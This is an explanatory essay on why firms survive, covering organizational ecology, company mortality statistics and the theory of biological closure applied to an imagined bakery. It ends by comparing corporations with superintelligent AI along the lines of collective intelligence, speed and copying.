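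## Does selection, rather than anyone's intention, explain which firms last?

People usually explain why a bureaucracy lasts by what people in or around it wanted. In *The population ecology of organizations*, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman (1977) looked instead at whole populations of organizations, such as all the breweries or newspapers in a country. They thought that an industry changes mainly because some firms die and people start different ones. Most researchers at the time assumed that organizations last by adapting to their surroundings, but Hannan and Freeman doubted that many could change fast enough. Their approach became known as organizational ecology.

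Suppose Britain had forty makers of paraffin lamps in 1976 and forty makers of bicycle lights in 1996. On the older view, the paraffin firms had switched products, whereas on Hannan and Freeman's view, most of them had closed and new firms had started making bicycle lights. If Hannan and Freeman are right, nobody needs to have foreseen what customers would want. Even if all the founders made the lamps they liked, the industry would end up suited to its customers, because only the firms whose lamps sold would still be there.

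### Why selection might favour firms that resist change

In 1984 Hannan and Freeman argued that selection favours organizations that cannot easily change. Kelly and Amburgey set out and then tested this argument in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (1991).

Customers, investors and employees often care more about whether an organization reliably delivers what it promised than about how cheaply it does so. Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service, and on 12 June 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for one person who didn't fit on the scheduled flight. The publicity was worth more than the cost of the flight. People also want organizations to be accountable, that is, able to show how they used their resources and which rules led to a decision. If a patient dies, for example, the family and perhaps a court will ask whether licensed doctors gave an accepted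 treatment.

An organization can only be reliable and accountable if it works in much the same way from one day to the next. Every day, Eastern needed spare aircraft, crews on call and a rule about when to use them. But such routines also make an organization hard to change, and people whose jobs depend on the present arrangement will defend it. So if customers and investors abandon unreliable organizations, the survivors will tend to be the ones that resist change, even if nobody wants that result.

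Hannan and Freeman called this resistance structural inertia, and they measured it against the pace of change outside. A firm that replaces its technology every ten years is inert if the technology in its industry changes every two. They applied the idea to an organization's core features: its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and the kinds of customer it serves. Changing these makes an organization less reliable for a while, so they predicted that it would also make the organization more likely to die, even if the new design would have been better once it was working. Aldous Lamps took this risk in 1985, when it changed its product.

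Hannan, Pólos and Carroll explained how this disruption spreads in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003). A change in one part of an organization can put other parts in breach of the new rules, so they have to change too. After General Motors decentralized in 1920, it had to rework its product policy, its finances and the way its divisions coordinated. Units miss opportunities while they reorganize, which leaves the organization with fewer resources. The danger is greater when the parts are closely connected and slow to respond.

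In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved from the theory's assumptions that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, meaning one that no new organizations enter. For example, suppose fifty lamp makers reorganize often and have a 20% chance of failing each year, while another fifty rarely reorganize and have a 5% chance. After ten years, we would expect about five of the first group and about thirty of the second to be left. The typical lamp maker would then be much more rigid, although no individual firm would have become more rigid.

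The result in this example comes entirely from the two death rates. If reorganizing made firms safer, the same process would favour flexible firms, so the theory depends on whether reorganizing makes firms more likely to die.

### Does changing a firm endanger it?

Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 US airlines from 1962 to 1985. The government deregulated the industry in October 1978, which gave airlines a good reason to change. They counted four kinds of strategic change: adding a product such as cargo, cutting back to a single product, diversifying by buying other businesses, and selling off businesses the airline already owned. Sixty-two airlines failed, including those that merged into another company. None of the four changes made a statistically significant difference to an airline's risk of failing, but larger airlines failed less often.

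This evidence against the theory is not very strong, because each kind of change happened only between 10 and 34 times, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Airlines also diversified and sold off businesses less often after deregulation than before it. Kelly and Amburgey count this against the theory too, because they took it to predict more change when the environment changes, but changing less in response to an upheaval seems like a form of inertia. They also found that an airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, so change can apparently become a routine too.

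Earlier tests had mixed results. In one study of voluntary organizations, those that changed their service area or sponsor were more likely to fail, but those that changed their goals or structure were not. Among savings and loan associations in California, three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five made no clear difference. In *Research*, an overview of his own work, Hannan describes a later study of nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Those that changed the basic terms on which they employed people suffered serious disruption and were more likely to fail.

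Hannan and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the research "generally supports the basic insights of the theory". That seems generous. They also accepted that there was no good basis for limiting the theory to four core features, and that researchers had treated a very wide variety as core. This makes the theory difficult to refute, because anyone can say that a harmless change didn't affect a core feature. In the studies that do support the theory, the organizations may have changed because they were already in trouble, as may the government agencies that rewrote their mission statements early.

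Some changes probably endanger some organizations, but the evidence doesn't show that change generally does. It therefore isn't clear that selection usually favours rigid firms.

### Do older firms change more slowly?

Hannan and Freeman also expected organizations to become more inert as they age. To test this, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2015), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, describe an organization by a list of features and count each feature that changes from one year to the next as one step. If Aldous Lamps replaced its product, machinery and customers in 1985 but kept its hierarchy and pay scale, it moved three of a possible five steps.

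They attribute a slowdown to people resisting changes to things they have got used to. In a new firm, nobody is attached to anything yet. As the firm ages, its members have on average been there longer, even if some leave every year, so more of them oppose any given change. Fewer features then change, which gives people even longer to get used to the existing ones.

Their data came from the patents of 61 biotechnology firms between 1987 and 1994. They judged how far each firm had moved by comparing the technical fields its new patents drew on with those its earlier patents drew on. Individual firms generally moved more slowly as they got older. An earlier study of the same data found that older firms took out more patents, but these stayed closer to the firms' previous work.

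Part of this slowdown may come from how Le Mens and colleagues measured it. Their formula averages over every patent a firm holds, including the old ones, which haven't moved. If a firm with five patents adds five more, each ten steps from anything it already has, the average movement is 50 divided by 10, or 5 steps. If a firm with 95 patents adds five at the same distance, the average is only half a step. Le Mens and colleagues adjusted for the number of patents and got similar results with other measures, but they present the analysis mainly as a proof of concept.

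Other evidence suggests that the effect of age depends on the feature. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, reviewed a study in which voluntary organizations became less likely to change core features, such as their sponsor, as they aged, but more likely to change peripheral ones, such as their chief executive. In another study, older semiconductor companies had moved further from their original strategies.

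### How the number of similar firms affects each one

A firm's chances of survival also depend on how many others like it exist, which no one in the firm controls. Ecologists call this number the population's density. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, attributes its effect to two opposing forces.

One force is legitimacy, which for Carroll means that people take a kind of organization for granted. The first car makers had trouble raising money and finding suitable workers, and suppliers and customers didn't understand what the firms were doing. Each new car maker made things a little easier for the next, but the three-hundredth can't have made much difference. The other force is competition, which grows faster than the number of firms because each new firm is a potential rival to all the others. Ten firms make 45 pairs of possible rivals, and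 twenty make 190.

A simple version of the model makes the logarithm of the founding rate a quadratic function of the number of organizations, *N*:

ln(founding rate) = *a* + *bN* − *cN*²

The *bN* term stands for legitimacy and the *cN*² term for competition. At first, each new organization encourages more foundings. The founding rate peaks at *N* = *b*/(2*c*), after which each new organization adds more competition than legitimacy. The same formula works for the death rate with the signs of *b* and *c* reversed, so as *N* grows, deaths become less likely and then more likely.

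Take some invented numbers, *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.0001. The peak is then at 100 organizations.

| Number of organizations | Founding rate compared with an empty field |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times |
| 200 | the same |
| 250 | 0.3 times |

*The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (Hannan and Freeman 1987) found a similar pattern in 479 foundings of national labour unions in the United States between 1836 and 1985. Its model replaced *N* with the logarithm of *N* in the first term, so that legitimacy would rise steeply and then level off. The founding rate was highest at about 100 unions, roughly twice the rate at 10. At 260 unions it would have fallen back to the rate at 10, but there were never more than 211. The number of unions also stopped growing quickly about forty years before their total membership began to rise sharply, so the number of organizations can apparently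 reach a limit while there are still plenty of people to recruit.

The curve alone doesn't prove that legitimacy caused the early rise. Hannan and Freeman point out that people can often learn how to run an organization only from inside one, so existing unions may simply have trained the founders of later ones. Carroll accepts that researchers infer legitimacy from the curve because nobody can now measure what people took for granted a century ago.

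Carroll says that the overwhelming majority of tests support the model. Singh and Lumsden also thought the evidence strong, but they noted exceptions. Among early telephone companies, for example, having more companies seems to have raised the death rate from the start. The model also can't explain what often happens later. It predicts that the number of firms should level off, but the number of American car makers peaked at almost 350 around 1910 and fell below 50 by 1945. The number of American brewers fell to 43 in 1983 and then rose to more than 400 by 1995, as small breweries and pubs that brewed their own beer opened.

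While trying to explain such collapses, Carroll and Hannan found that organizations founded in crowded periods have higher death rates for the rest of their lives. They suggest that these organizations start with too few resources to set themselves up properly, or have to settle for customers nobody else wants. The effect is too small to account for the collapses, but many other studies have found it. It is some of the best evidence that survival depends partly on things nobody in the firm intended, since even a competently managed firm may be more likely to fail because of when it was founded.

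### Do firms become safer as they get older?

The "liability of newness" is the idea that young organizations are the most likely to die, because their staff are still learning their jobs and how to work together, and they have to win customers from better-known competitors. A 1983 study by Freeman, Carroll and Hannan found that the death rate falls with age, and many other studies found the same. But new organizations are usually also small, and small ones find it harder to borrow money and attract staff. According to Hannan's overview, a 1994 study that accounted for changes in size found that the risk of dying rises with age.

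The "liability of adolescence" is the idea that new organizations are safe at first because they can live on the money they started with. Their risk of failure rises as the money runs out, and later falls again. The "liability of senescence" is the idea that old organizations are more at risk because they accumulate rules and stale relationships. They may also be suited to conditions that no longer exist.

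We can't tell which is right from how death rates change with age alone, because the weakest firms die first. The hundred imaginary lamp makers had an overall death rate of 12.5% in the first year. After ten years it would be about 7%, since nearly all the fragile firms would be gone. Lamp makers would seem to become safer with experience, even though each surviving firm would be just as likely to die as it was at the start.

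### How long do listed companies last?

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, tested these ideas on 26,561 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. They therefore measured a company's age roughly from when it joined the stock market, which may be decades after its founding.

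The study found that the hazard rate was about the same at every age. A company that had been listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. The exception was the first few years, when somewhat fewer companies died than a constant rate would predict, which fits the liability of adolescence.

One of their estimates of the hazard rate is 0.058 a year. If the rate is constant, the share of companies left after *t* years is *e*^(−0.058*t*), and the half-life is 0.693/0.058, or about 12 years. Only *e*^(−2.9), or about 5.5%, of listed companies would last fifty years, as Aldous Lamps has. The average lifespan would be 1/0.058, or about 17 years, well short of the thirty or so that Stross gave corporations in his 2010 post.

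The paper gives four estimates of the half-life:

| Method | Half-life |
| --- | --- |
| Only companies that were born and died during the period | 7.0 years |
| Constant hazard rate, with survivors included | 11.9 years |
| Kaplan–Meier, with survivors included | 10.5 years |
| Nelson–Aalen, with survivors included | 10.8 years |

The first figure is too low because it leaves out every company that was still alive in 2009. Suppose three companies die after 2, 5 and 8 years and a fourth is still alive after 25. Counting only the dead companies gives three deaths in 15 company-years, a rate of 0.2, while including the fourth gives three deaths in 40 company-years, or 0.075. The second method in the table includes the surviving companies in this way for the whole database.

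The last two methods estimate the risk separately for each year of age, rather than assuming a constant rate, and combine the results. Daepp and colleagues then fitted a curve to them. The Kaplan–Meier curve levels off at 7.5% of companies surviving, so almost 10% survive after fifty years, compared with 5.5% under a constant rate. The methods give similar estimates for the first decade or so but very different ones for the companies that last longest.

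Extending any of these rates to centuries is risky. Using a hazard rate of about 0.1, Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million companies, 4,500 would reach a hundred years and none would reach two hundred. With their other estimate of 0.058, about 300,000 would reach a hundred. Japan alone has tens of thousands of companies that old, many of them small family businesses that were never on a stock market. Even the builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578 and reputedly the longest-lived company, went into liquidation in 2006, when another company bought its assets.

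Most of the companies that "died" in this study did not fail. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of the deaths, while bankruptcies caused only 4.5% and liquidations 3.5%. Many of the other companies had only left the stock market. If we count only bankruptcies and liquidations, the hazard rate falls from 0.058 to about 0.005 and the half-life rises to about 150 years. That estimate is too optimistic, because a failing company may find a buyer before it goes bankrupt, and the database lists the cause of another 28% of deaths only as "other". If all of those were failures too, the half-life would be about 33 years. As with the imagined sale of Aldous Lamps's workshop in 1998, how long a firm lasts depends on whether we follow the legal entity or the business.

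Popular figures for corporate lifespans often come from the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. They measure how long a company stays in the index, not how long it survives. If the index replaces 20 companies a year, the average stay is 25 years. The department store chain Macy's dropped out in 2020 because its market value had fallen, but it stayed in business. A shorter average stay may only mean that large companies are overtaking or buying each other more often.

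More recent figures for ordinary businesses differ from those for listed companies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks new private workplaces, which include new branches of existing firms. About a fifth close within a year and about half within five years. Of those that opened in the year to March 2013, roughly 35% were still operating ten years later. The closure rate falls from about 20% in the first year to an average of about 7% a year between the fifth and the tenth. The liability of newness predicts this fall, but it would also occur if the weakest businesses closed first. Listed companies may not show the same pattern because most survived their riskiest years before joining the stock market.

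### Luck, skill and the wish to survive

Aldous Lamps changed its business three times in fifty years. Suppose sixty-four companies had started out like it, and each time they needed a new product the directors chose one at random, with an even chance of finding customers. After three changes we would expect eight companies to be left. The directors of each could tell a story of three shrewd decisions. Anyone who studied only those eight companies would probably conclude that they were good at surviving, and perhaps that they were aiming to survive.

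Real directors don't choose at random, and some are better than others at spotting what will sell. Aldous Lamps survived because its directors chose to try bicycle lights and because customers bought them. But we can't judge the directors' skill from the company's survival unless we also know how many similar companies tried something equally sensible and closed.

If companies steadily got better at surviving, their hazard rate should fall as they age. Among listed companies it hardly falls. They may still be learning, since their competitors may be improving just as fast, but this is no evidence that old companies have become very good at surviving. Selection doesn't build up that skill very well either, because a surviving company has no offspring to inherit its methods, although other people may copy them.

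The number of mergers also counts against the view that companies act in order to last. A company's directors and shareholders usually have to approve its sale, so in many of these mergers, people who could have kept the company independent chose to sell it.

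## Do firms maintain themselves in the way organisms do?

Selection can explain which firms survive, but it doesn't explain how any one firm keeps going. To last, a firm has to repair its machines and replace the people who leave. Organisms also repair themselves, and Stross said that companies replace employees much as a body replaces its cells. Philosophers of biology have worked out fairly precisely what a body does to maintain itself, so we can check how far the comparison holds.

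### Functions that nobody assigned

An oven is for baking because its maker designed it for that. Nobody designed the heart, but we still say that it is for pumping blood, and not for making the noise that a doctor listens to. One common explanation is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts helped animals to survive by pumping. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that this makes a heart's function a fact about its ancestors, whatever the heart does for the animal that has it now. They propose instead that a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

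1. The part helps to maintain the organization of the system it belongs to.
2. That organization in turn produces and maintains the part.
3. The system produces different parts that contribute in different ways.

The heart meets all three, because it keeps the body alive and the body builds and repairs it. Oxygen fails the second condition because the body needs it but doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call it useful rather than functional. A candle flame fails the third. It sustains itself by melting wax and drawing in air, but it has no separate parts with separate jobs. A part can have a function without being indispensable. Eyes, for example, have a function even though blind people find other ways to live.

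On this account, such a system has a goal, which is to go on existing, because it will stop unless its parts work in certain ways. A company that passed the test could therefore have survival as a goal of its own even if no director cared about it. But this is a very thin kind of goal, since a company could have it just because its own activity keeps it going, without the company or anything in it trying to survive.

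### Constraints and closure

To apply the test to a company, we need a more exact idea of what it means for parts to maintain each other. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, begin by separating processes from constraints. Suppose a process turns A into B. Something else, C, is a constraint on that process over a given period if:

- the process goes differently under C's influence than it would without it, and
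- the features of C that make this difference stay the same while the process runs.

In each heartbeat, chemical energy in the muscle cells becomes the movement of blood. The heart's structure is a constraint because it directs this change and is the same afterwards, unlike the energy, which the beat uses up. Over the years the structure would decay if the body didn't keep repairing it, and the repairs depend on other constraints, such as the blood vessels that supply the heart.

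Constraint A depends on constraint B when B guides a process that makes or repairs something A needs in order to work. The dependence is direct if B guides the last step in making at least one such thing. A set of constraints has closure when each member depends directly on another member, each helps to maintain another (directly or not), and the set can't be split into two closed sets.

Many processes form cycles without having closure. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, discuss the water cycle, in which rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes and seas, and these feed the clouds. The water doesn't make the slopes that guide it, and the cycle would continue even if no river deepened its bed. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) calls this looser arrangement a closure of processes, and gives candles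 and tornadoes as further examples.

The Thames, to which Blackstone compared the corporation, fails this test. The circle of sales, wages and work that kept Aldous Lamps in business also fails it if we look only at the flow of money and goods. To find closure in a company, we have to look at what directs that flow, and then at what maintains the things that direct it.

### Testing a bakery

Suppose a company called Tamar Bread runs one bakery in Plymouth with a staff of twelve, including a manager and a bookkeeper. These are its main constraints:

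| Constraint | What it directs | What maintains it inside the company | What maintains it outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | who may sign and borrow for the company | the bookkeeper files a yearly statement | the companies register and the courts |
| Oven | dough and heat into bread | bakers clean it and change its seals | its manufacturer and a visiting engineer |
| Recipes | flour, water and yeast into dough | bakers correct them and teach them | very little |
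| Payroll routine | takings into wages | the bookkeeper runs and corrects it | the bank and the tax rules |
| Hiring routine | applicants into posts | the manager uses and revises it | employment law |
| Staff | nearly all the work | hiring fills the posts, and older bakers train new ones | homes, schools and hospitals |

Flour, gas and cash aren't in the table, because baking and spending use them up. They are inflows, like food for an animal. Bakers get tired during a shift, but they have usually recovered by the next one. They still count as constraints because Montévil and Mossio allow for temporary changes. An enzyme, for example, changes when it binds to another molecule but has returned to its original state by the end of the reaction.

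Several parts of the company help maintain each other. Bakers keep the recipes up to date, and the recipes help new recruits learn to make Tamar's bread. The manager maintains the hiring routine, which will eventually be used to hire the next manager. The bookkeeper runs the payroll, which gives the staff a reason to stay. The oven helps maintain the staff only indirectly, by baking the bread whose sales fund their wages, but the definition allows that.

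Tamar depends on outside institutions to maintain its charter. Its bookkeeper contributes by filing a statement, since the registrar can strike off a company that stops filing. But the registrar takes the last step in keeping Tamar on the register, and the courts give the entry its legal force.

If we treat the staff as a single constraint, the other five rows of the table form a closed set, so the bakery passes the test as written. But every loop in that set goes through the staff. Without them, nothing in the bakery would maintain anything else, since a recipe can't repair an oven and a payroll routine can't revise a hiring routine. So the result depends on whether the staff are parts of the company.

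### Are the staff parts of the firm?

Montévil and Mossio briefly consider a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. They think the group probably doesn't maintain itself in the way an organism does, because hunting maintains the others only indirectly. Tamar's wages also maintain people only indirectly, since a baker who has been paid still has to shop, cook, eat and sleep, and the company directs none of this.

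Training is different because it needs no later step outside the bakery. If the oven has a hot corner, a new baker learns about it from an older one. The definition requires only one direct link, so the staff qualify. This test seems too easy to pass, since a baker who learned about the hot corner at Tamar and everything else in life somewhere else would count as much as a heart that the body built from scratch. Montévil and Mossio also say that they have no theoretical justification yet for requiring direct links, although this requirement excludes the hunters and cooks.

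Bakers might instead be like the cells of an animal, which are closed systems inside a larger one. Montévil and Mossio argue that a single cell usually makes a negligible difference to the animal, and that only tissues and organs act as constraints on its processes. This fits a company of fifty thousand people better than a bakery, where losing one good baker could halve croissant output. But even that company gives its staff little more than money and training, whereas a cell gets all its food and oxygen through the body.

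Montévil and Mossio point out that the parts of an organism depend on the whole for their existence, whereas the components of a computer don't disintegrate when someone takes it apart. If Tamar closed, its bakers and oven would still exist. Only the posts and the payroll and hiring routines would be gone, and these are much the same things that Weber thought made a bureaucracy durable.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided the problem by defining an organization as decisions that lead to further decisions, and treating its members as part of its surroundings. Roth and Valentinov (2026), in *Organisation and Function*, use his work to study what organizations do for society. Defining the staff as outsiders doesn't close the loops, because people still make every decision. On Luhmann's definition, the most important constraint on the organization therefore lies outside it.

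The staff's own purposes are less of an obstacle to closure than they seem. Chassagnon (2013) quotes the claim that employees often identify with their firm's goals without considering their own economic interests. Even when they don't, closure depends on what a baker does, whatever the motive. Unlike a heart, a baker can resign, but a company that can hire replacements copes with this much as a body does when it replaces its enzymes.

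The owners of a profitable bakery might close it because they want to retire, even though the loops that maintain it are all working. That doesn't prove that the bakery wasn't maintaining itself, since a healthy cow maintains itself too and a farmer can still slaughter it.

### Where does the firm end?

Tamar Bread can also depend on the courts and still be a closed system. Every closed system relies on some constraints that it doesn't maintain, as animals rely on gravity. A court differs from a sack of flour because it isn't used up when it settles a dispute, but both can be outside the company as long as the constraints inside it maintain each other.

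The boundary also matters because, according to Montévil and Mossio, we should attribute closure only to the largest set of constraints that depend on each other. The heart and lungs maintain each other, but only the whole body is closed. Companies pay taxes that support courts and schools, which in turn help maintain companies. So perhaps society is the closed system, and the bakery is part of it in the way a lung is part of a body.

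One reply uses their own definition, which requires a constraint to make a difference. England's courts depend on companies in general, but they would be the same without Tamar's taxes. Tamar is therefore more like a single cell than a lung, and could have its own closure within the larger one.

We can choose a boundary without making the answer arbitrary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats closure as a hypothesis about a stated boundary, scale and period, which researchers can test by disturbing the supposed constraints. Tamar replaces nobody in an ordinary week, so we would see little sign of a loop, but it may replace everyone over thirty years. If the manager stopped using the hiring routine and posts stayed empty, that would be evidence that the staff depend on the routine. If we drew the boundary around the company, we would find that its routines maintain each other but most of what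 keeps the staff alive is outside. If we extended the boundary to include their homes, schools and hospitals, many more loops would close, but we would be describing something more like a city than a firm.

Montévil and Mossio also suggest treating closure as a matter of degree. They imagine expanding a region until it contains a whole cell, counting the dependencies inside it as it grows. The count should rise quickly within the cell and level off at its edge. For a bakery, it would probably keep rising well beyond the building. Their measure uses physical space, which suits cells better than a company whose payroll runs on a server in another country. The count would also change if we treated the staff as twelve constraints instead of one. The measure can't give us a reliable score for the bakery, but it does suggest that a firm is much less closed than an animal.

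Work that applies these ideas to human institutions has mostly made weaker claims. McQuade (2019) describes a system of human interaction in which each process provides the conditions for another, but which relies on outsiders to maintain some basic constraints. That is a closure of processes, and McQuade suggests that the community of scientists has a similar structure. McQuade (2022) calls the firm an adaptive system of mutually compatible processes, and rejects the ideas that it is one entrepreneur's instrument or a "super-individual".

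Dividends are a difficult case for the organizational account. Tamar's owners may have started the company to earn dividends, but these take money out of it. Paying them therefore helps maintain the company only if the owners would otherwise close it or refuse to invest. Mossio and colleagues have the same difficulty with reproductive organs, which don't keep an individual animal alive. They suggest that these organs have a function in a larger system that continues across generations. Dividends could similarly have a function in an economy where people invest in new companies because old ones have paid dividends.

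### Do institutions get their functions from the problems they solve?

Hindriks and Guala (2019), in *The functions of institutions*, argue that institutions persist because of the benefits people get from them. They use a definition of function that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 and that is also consistent with the organizational account. On this definition, the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. For Hindriks and Guala, Z is a benefit of cooperation. Without money, for instance, a baker who wanted shoes would have to find a shoemaker who wanted bread. Money solves this problem, and people keep using it because each person is better off accepting it as long as everyone else does.

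In their theory, an institution is a set of rules that people have an incentive to follow as long as others do. The people needn't share an aim. University staff may care only about prestige, and a church may last because it holds a community together, although its official purpose is worship.

On this view, Tamar Bread lasts because its customers, staff and owners all do better with it than without it. Unlike closure, this explains why Tamar may go out of business if a supermarket next door starts selling similar bread at half the price, even though its hiring and training still work perfectly. But the theory is better at explaining why there are bakeries than why this one has survived. In *Institutions and Functions*, Guala and Hindriks distinguish types of institution by the problems they solve, and every bakery in Plymouth solves roughly the same problem.

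The two accounts also differ over harmful practices. In the nineteenth century, some bakers added alum to their dough to make cheap flour look whiter. On the organizational account, adding alum had a function if it kept a bakery in business and the bakery continued the practice. Hindriks and Guala would look for a benefit of cooperation, which the customers who ate the alum didn't get. They also separate this kind of function from the values we use to judge an institution, such as fairness.

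In *What's Wrong with Dysfunctional Institutions?*, Burelli considers whether an institution that fails in its function is bad in the way a heart that doesn't pump is bad. The alum example suggests caution, because a practice can work very well for a company but badly for all its customers.

### The same bakery with rented software

Now suppose that Tamar's owners replace all twelve staff. They rent an AI agent from a supplier to order the flour, keep the accounts and control a set of machines that mix the dough, load the oven and clean it. Some of the old loops still close and others open:

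| | With human staff | With rented software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes | bakers correct and teach them | the agent corrects them and follows them |
| Oven | bakers clean it and report faults | the machines clean it, and the agent books the engineer |
| Payments | wages keep the staff from leaving | a fee keeps the agent running |
| Replacing workers | the manager hires, and bakers train | the supplier trains and installs a new model |
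| Keeping workers going | twelve households | the supplier's data centres |
| Charter | the register and the courts | the register and the courts |

The agent's bread sales pay the fee that keeps it running. This is another circle of money, and the fee only buys access to the software. The supplier creates the agent's abilities by training a model, and would have trained it without Tamar's custom. Tamar therefore doesn't maintain the model, just as it doesn't maintain the courts.

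One loop does survive in a new form. The agent can keep and update notes on the oven's hot corner and the cafés that pay late, and the next version can read them. These notes in turn help to make a general-purpose model into Tamar's baker.

The human staff chose and trained their own successors, which the rented agent doesn't do. When one baker resigned, eleven people who knew the work remained. If the supplier withdraws the model, nobody may be left to find a replacement. The supplier could also change the model overnight, which would change how the bakery runs. Bich has argued in the journal *Ratio* that living things maintain themselves by controlling their own internal dynamics as well as by replacing their parts. By that standard too, the bakery has become less like an organism.

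Mossio and Bich knew of no clear example of closure in a system with no living things among its working parts, apart from theoretical and computer models. They were discussing chemistry and physics, but their doubt also applies to the automated bakery, though not to the original one, which had people among its parts.

Even with no people in it, the bakery depends on outsiders, because they still produce and maintain the workers it needs. Tamar could reduce this dependence further by owning a copy of the model and running it on its own computers. The agent could then order a new server when an old one wore out, and copy the model across. Tamar would still need others to make the chips and generate the electricity. To do both itself, it would have to take over a large part of an industrial economy.

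## How far does the comparison between corporations and advanced AI hold?

Replacing bakers with software changes a company because software and people differ. Those differences also limit what we can learn about AI from companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI might kill everyone, listed these differences in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He compared companies with a paperclip maximizer much more capable than any AI of the time, but by late 2026, parts of his description fit existing systems.

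### Three forms of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could exceed ours, which *Superintelligence 5* summarizes for a reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together, and it improves by adding members or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence can do things people can't do in practice, much as people can do things other animals can't.

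*Are corporations superintelligent?*, from AISafety.info, explains that companies come closest to the collective form of superintelligence. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. AISafety.info also doubts that ten thousand average physicists could have invented general relativity, as Einstein did.

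Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for groups far more capable than any that exist today. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues similarly require a superintelligence to be more capable than a large organization of people. Today's corporations aren't superintelligent by either definition, mainly because both use existing organizations as the benchmark. It is more useful to ask which tasks a company does better than its best employee.

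### Work that many people can share

Many engineers can share the work of designing an aircraft, so Boeing can produce a far better airliner than any one of them could alone. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best professionals. The company could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The test was imperfect because Kasparov had been reading the forum where they discussed their plans.

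Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, points out that a group can also ask everyone for ideas and use the best one. As the group grows, each added person improves the result by less. Suppose ideas score 100 on average, and about two-thirds score between 90 and 110. The best of ten ideas would score about 115, the best of a hundred about 125, and the best of a thousand about 132.

The group also has to recognize the best idea. When the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one commentator took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. A company of Go players would probably have rejected that move if one of them had suggested it. Recognizing the best idea matters less when ideas are easy to test. A shop can try two versions of its website and keep the one that sells more without knowing why it does, but it can't test a merger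 that way.

Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at it than their smartest employee. He may be underrating good organization. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 experiment in which groups solved visual puzzles, negotiated over limited resources and played checkers. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and their performance depended more on how well the members could coordinate than on how intelligent they were.

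### Speed and copying

Dividing a job among more people can save only so much time. Suppose one engineer at Aldous Lamps takes 100 hours to design a street lamp, and 10 of those hours go on steps that can't be shared. With *n* engineers, the job takes at least 10 + 90/*n* hours. That is 19 hours with ten engineers and 10.9 with a hundred, and never less than 10. One engineer working ten times as fast would take 10 hours, but ten engineers working at that speed could finish in 1.9.

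Companies are often slower than their own employees. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the American chain Target, an employee can react immediately. But *Superintelligence 5* points out that any thinking the company does about theft has to go into its procedures beforehand, perhaps over months or years.

Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to act faster than people or companies could respond, and to run more cooperating copies of itself as it gained computing power. AI agents now do some of this. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that start copies of themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language into another in less than two weeks.

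In 2026 OpenAI also used AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues count this among the things AI can so far do only at great expense. Suppose a similar proof took 10,000 agents 80 hours, or two weeks of office time. Many companies have more than 10,000 employees, but none could hire 10,000 capable mathematicians for two weeks, brief them all and then let them go.

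Copies of an AI system are also getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, a faster fall than any employer has seen in wages. The saving would be smaller if the most useful AI systems kept needing more computing power, which Genewein and colleagues say is possible.

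More agents won't necessarily produce proportionally more results. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), Petter Holme argues that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and gives the diminishing returns to academic science as an example. One member of the Bostrom reading group estimated that major advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organized. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Teams of AI agents might avoid organizational problems by sharing results faster than people can, but they will face the same difficulty as human scientists if the easy discoveries are gone.

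### Can a company improve its own thinking?

A company can train its staff, buy them better software and reorganize them, but it can't redesign their brains. Yudkowsky adds that companies rarely try even the improvements available to them. Few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. This may be because the results often embarrass overconfident managers.

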